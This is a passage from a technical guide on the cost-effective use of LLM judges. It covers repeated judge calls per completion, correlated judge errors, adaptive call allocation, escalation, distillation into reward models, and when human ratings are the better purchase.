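Several judge calls per completion are worth making when completions are expensive, calls are cheap and judges are noisy. Suppose Sonnet 5.5 writes completions of 1,000 tokens at $0.01 each, and Haiku 5.5 judges them at $0.0004 per call. If b is 1 and w is 0.5, the best k is √(25 × 0.5) = 3.5. For the same money, four calls per completion give an average with 16% less variance than one call. With Sonnet as the judge, at $0.008 per call, the formula gives 0.8, so one call is best. Three calls would increase the variance by 47%, because the developer could afford only about half as many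 completions.

Shared error lowers the return. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the shared part, ρw, doesn't shrink as the developer adds judges. It behaves like extra variance between completions:

k = √((g/c) × (1 − ρ)w / (b + ρw))

At the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured, the best k in the Haiku example falls from 3.5 to 2.5, and the saving in variance falls from 16% to 7%. If all the judges overrate every completion by the same amount, neither more calls nor more completions will help.

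The formula is for estimating averages, such as when comparing two versions of a model. Best-of-N sampling and GRPO depend on the scores of individual completions, so it can be worth making more calls per completion than the formula gives.

### What repeated calls achieve in practice

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured how repeated judge calls affect the choice between completions. They used 1,753 examples from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, each with one correct completion and three worse ones. The judge scored every completion from 1 to 10, and an example counted as correct only if the correct completion had the highest mean score without a tie. The table gives the accuracy of three OpenAI models for different numbers of calls per completion.

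| Judge | One call | Two calls | Three calls | Five calls | Eight calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

For all three models, three calls gave about 70% of the gain from eight. Eight calls cost only five times as much as one, because the provider charges once for the input when a developer requests several outputs together. With the same pricing, three calls would cost about 2.1 times as much as one.

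Much of the gain comes from breaking ties. With GPT-5.4, going from one call to eight cut ties from 20.4% of examples to 4.5%. If every tie was between the correct answer and one other, a coin flip would raise accuracy to 81.9% for one call and 83.8% for eight, leaving a gain of only about two points. The real gain under fair tie-breaking is probably larger, since some ties may have involved more answers or only wrong ones. But a single call's token probabilities also break ties, so they are worth trying before paying for repeated calls.

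Changing the model or the prompt can also be a better use of money. Eight calls to GPT-5.4 mini cost 1.2 times as much as one call to GPT-5.4 and were 7.5 points more accurate. Adding one sentence to the prompt, such as an instruction to check whether the mathematical reasoning is valid, raised GPT-5.4's single-call accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% at almost no extra cost. The best result, 85.8%, came from eight calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 with the added sentence, at 1.3 times the cost of one GPT-5.4 call.

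Lail and Markham called the same model repeatedly, so their gains come from reducing random variation between calls, not from combining different judges. They also switched off the models' reasoning, and reasoning might reduce that variation without extra calls. Because each example has a correct answer, the results don't show whether extra calls help when people disagree.

### Spending calls where scores vary

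Some completions get almost the same score on every call, so repeating those calls wastes money. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, give each new call to the completion with the highest

estimated variance of its scores / number of calls so far

This spreads the calls roughly in proportion to the variances. Suppose two completions have score variances of 0.2 and 1.8, and the developer can afford 20 calls. With ten calls each, the standard errors of their mean scores are 0.14 and 0.42. With two calls for the first completion and 18 for the second, both standard errors are 0.32. The developer would need 36 calls in total to reduce the larger error to 0.32 with an equal split.

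The variances are unknown in practice, so the method first makes the same number of calls for every completion, then uses a cautious upper estimate of each variance.

Saha and colleagues tested this on 1,000 HelpSteer2 answers. They collected 30 scores per answer on each of four attributes from two small models, then simulated calls by drawing from those scores. The table shows the largest error in any answer's mean score, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge.

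| Calls in total | Helpfulness, equal calls | Helpfulness, adaptive | Complexity, equal calls | Complexity, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.413 | 0.265 | 0.437 | 0.368 |
| 100,000 | 0.291 | 0.220 | 0.320 | 0.287 |

For helpfulness, 50,000 adaptively allocated calls did better than 100,000 divided equally, so adaptive allocation more than halved the number of calls needed to do as well as equal division. The reduction was smaller for complexity.

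These budgets allow 50 or 100 calls per answer, and the method used about 20 per answer before it began to adapt. When the researchers shortened this first stage to about 11 calls per answer, the method's advantage over dividing calls equally had almost disappeared by 50,000 calls. A developer who can make only three to five calls per completion can't use the method this way, because variances estimated from so few calls would be too unreliable to guide the rest.

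The method is also designed to limit the largest error, which isn't what every developer needs. A developer filtering out completions that score below 3, for example, needs precision only near the cut-off. If one call has a standard deviation of 0.8, it takes about three calls to put a true mean of 3.9 two standard errors from the cut-off, but 64 calls for a true mean of 3.2. The developer could stop early on clear cases and accept some mistakes on very close ones. Saha and colleagues mention concentrating on cases near decision boundaries as future work.

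### Cheaper ways to keep a spread

A developer can also get a spread of scores without running a full panel of judges on every completion, but each way of doing this leaves out part of what a panel measures.

| Method | Cost per completion | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | One judge call | One judge's uncertainty about its score | Differences between judges |
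| Several output heads | One pass through a reward model | Differences between small final layers | Errors of the network they share |
| Escalation | A few cheap calls, plus a panel for some completions | The panel's spread on escalated completions | The panel's spread on all the others |
| Distillation | One pass through a reward model, after training on panel scores | The panel's typical spread on similar completions | One judge's objection to a particular completion |

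Output heads are cheap because nearly all the computation takes place in the network they share. An ensemble of separate reward models needs a full pass through each one and, usually, enough memory to hold them all. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid even the extra heads. (This is not the team that studied diverging preferences.) They calculate the uncertainty from the final embedding e of a single reward model:

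uncertainty = constant × √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

M summarises the embeddings of all the answers in the training data. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the training data contain 100 answers at (1, 0) and four at (0, 1). If the constant is 1 and we ignore a small correction, a new answer at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, and one at (0, 1) has √(1/4) = 0.5. The measure is high for answers unlike those in the training data. It ignores the training labels, so the uncertainty at (1, 0) would still be 0.1 even if people had disagreed about all 100 answers there.

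Escalation can cut the cost of a panel considerably. Three Haiku 5.5 calls for each of the 80,000 completions cost $96. Sending the 20% with the most varied scores to three Sonnet 5.5 judges adds $384, for a total of $480, compared with $1,920 for sending every completion to the Sonnet judges. But completions on which the Haiku judges agree don't get a second check, even if all three judges are wrong. Escalating a small random sample of those completions as well would let the developer estimate how often this happens.

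Escalation worked poorly for Lail and Markham. The variance of the small model's scores barely predicted mistakes (AUROC 0.60). When they used that variance to decide how many GPT-5.4 calls each answer received, accuracy was 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Eight calls to the small model alone were more accurate and cost less. Rescoring only some of the four answers also rarely changed which one won. Escalation might do better when each completion needs its own decision, such as whether to send it to a person.

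Distillation is most attractive in long training runs. Five Sonnet judges could score 10,000 completions for $400, and the developer could train a distributional reward model on those scores. The reward model could then score the 80,000 completions on each of ten passes without further judge calls, whereas scoring them with the panel would cost $32,000. These figures leave out the cost of training and running the reward model. The language model's completions may also become unlike those the panel scored as training changes it, so the developer should keep sending some new ones to the panel. Neither cost study tested distillation.

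### Another judge or another human rating?

At the illustrative price of $5 per human rating that Saha and colleagues use, a sixth Sonnet judge for all 80,000 completions costs as much as 128 human ratings. At Kohli's correlation, the sixth judge would reduce the error variance of the panel's mean by only 4%. With one human rating on each of 128 completions, the developer could estimate the panel's average bias to within about 0.09 points, if the differences between human and panel scores have a standard deviation of 1. The human ratings are the better purchase here because adding judges cannot reveal an error they all share.

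But 128 ratings are too few to validate the panel's variance. At four ratings per completion, they would cover 32 completions, and the 95% interval for a correlation would extend about 0.35 in each direction. In the validation study described earlier, the 17,500 ratings would cost $87,500 and the 6,000 judge calls would cost $48.

Because judge calls are such a small part of that budget, a validation set should have many judges. Suppose 400 completions each have four raters and five judges, and the true correlation between the two variances is 0.5. If the judges' variances are as noisy as the raters', the expected correlation is only 0.13:

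| Addition to the validation set | Extra cost | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.13 |
| One more judge | $3.20 | 0.14 |
| One more rater | $2,000 | 0.14 |
| Twenty more judges | $64 | 0.20 |

A large panel is therefore a cheap first test. If disagreement among 25 judges doesn't track human disagreement, five similar judges are unlikely to be useful. If it does, the developer still has to check the smaller panel they plan to use.

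### How to spend the money

The table suggests starting points for four purposes. No study has compared all these options.

| Purpose | What the developer needs | Where to start | When to spend more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking completions | An accurate mean | One call with token probabilities, or three calls if the probabilities aren't available | Ties are common, or a test against human choices shows a gain |
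| Filtering out bad completions | A mean that is accurate near the cut-off | Three calls, from different judges if possible | The mean is close to the cut-off, or one judge reports a serious fault |
| Flagging completions for people | A useful order from least to most contested | Five or more different judges, or a distilled variance, plus a random sample of unflagged completions | People find many contested completions in the random sample |
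| Estimating human disagreement | The spread of people's ratings | About 25 human ratings per completion on a small set | The panel's variance predicts the human variance on new completions, which justifies using it on a larger set |
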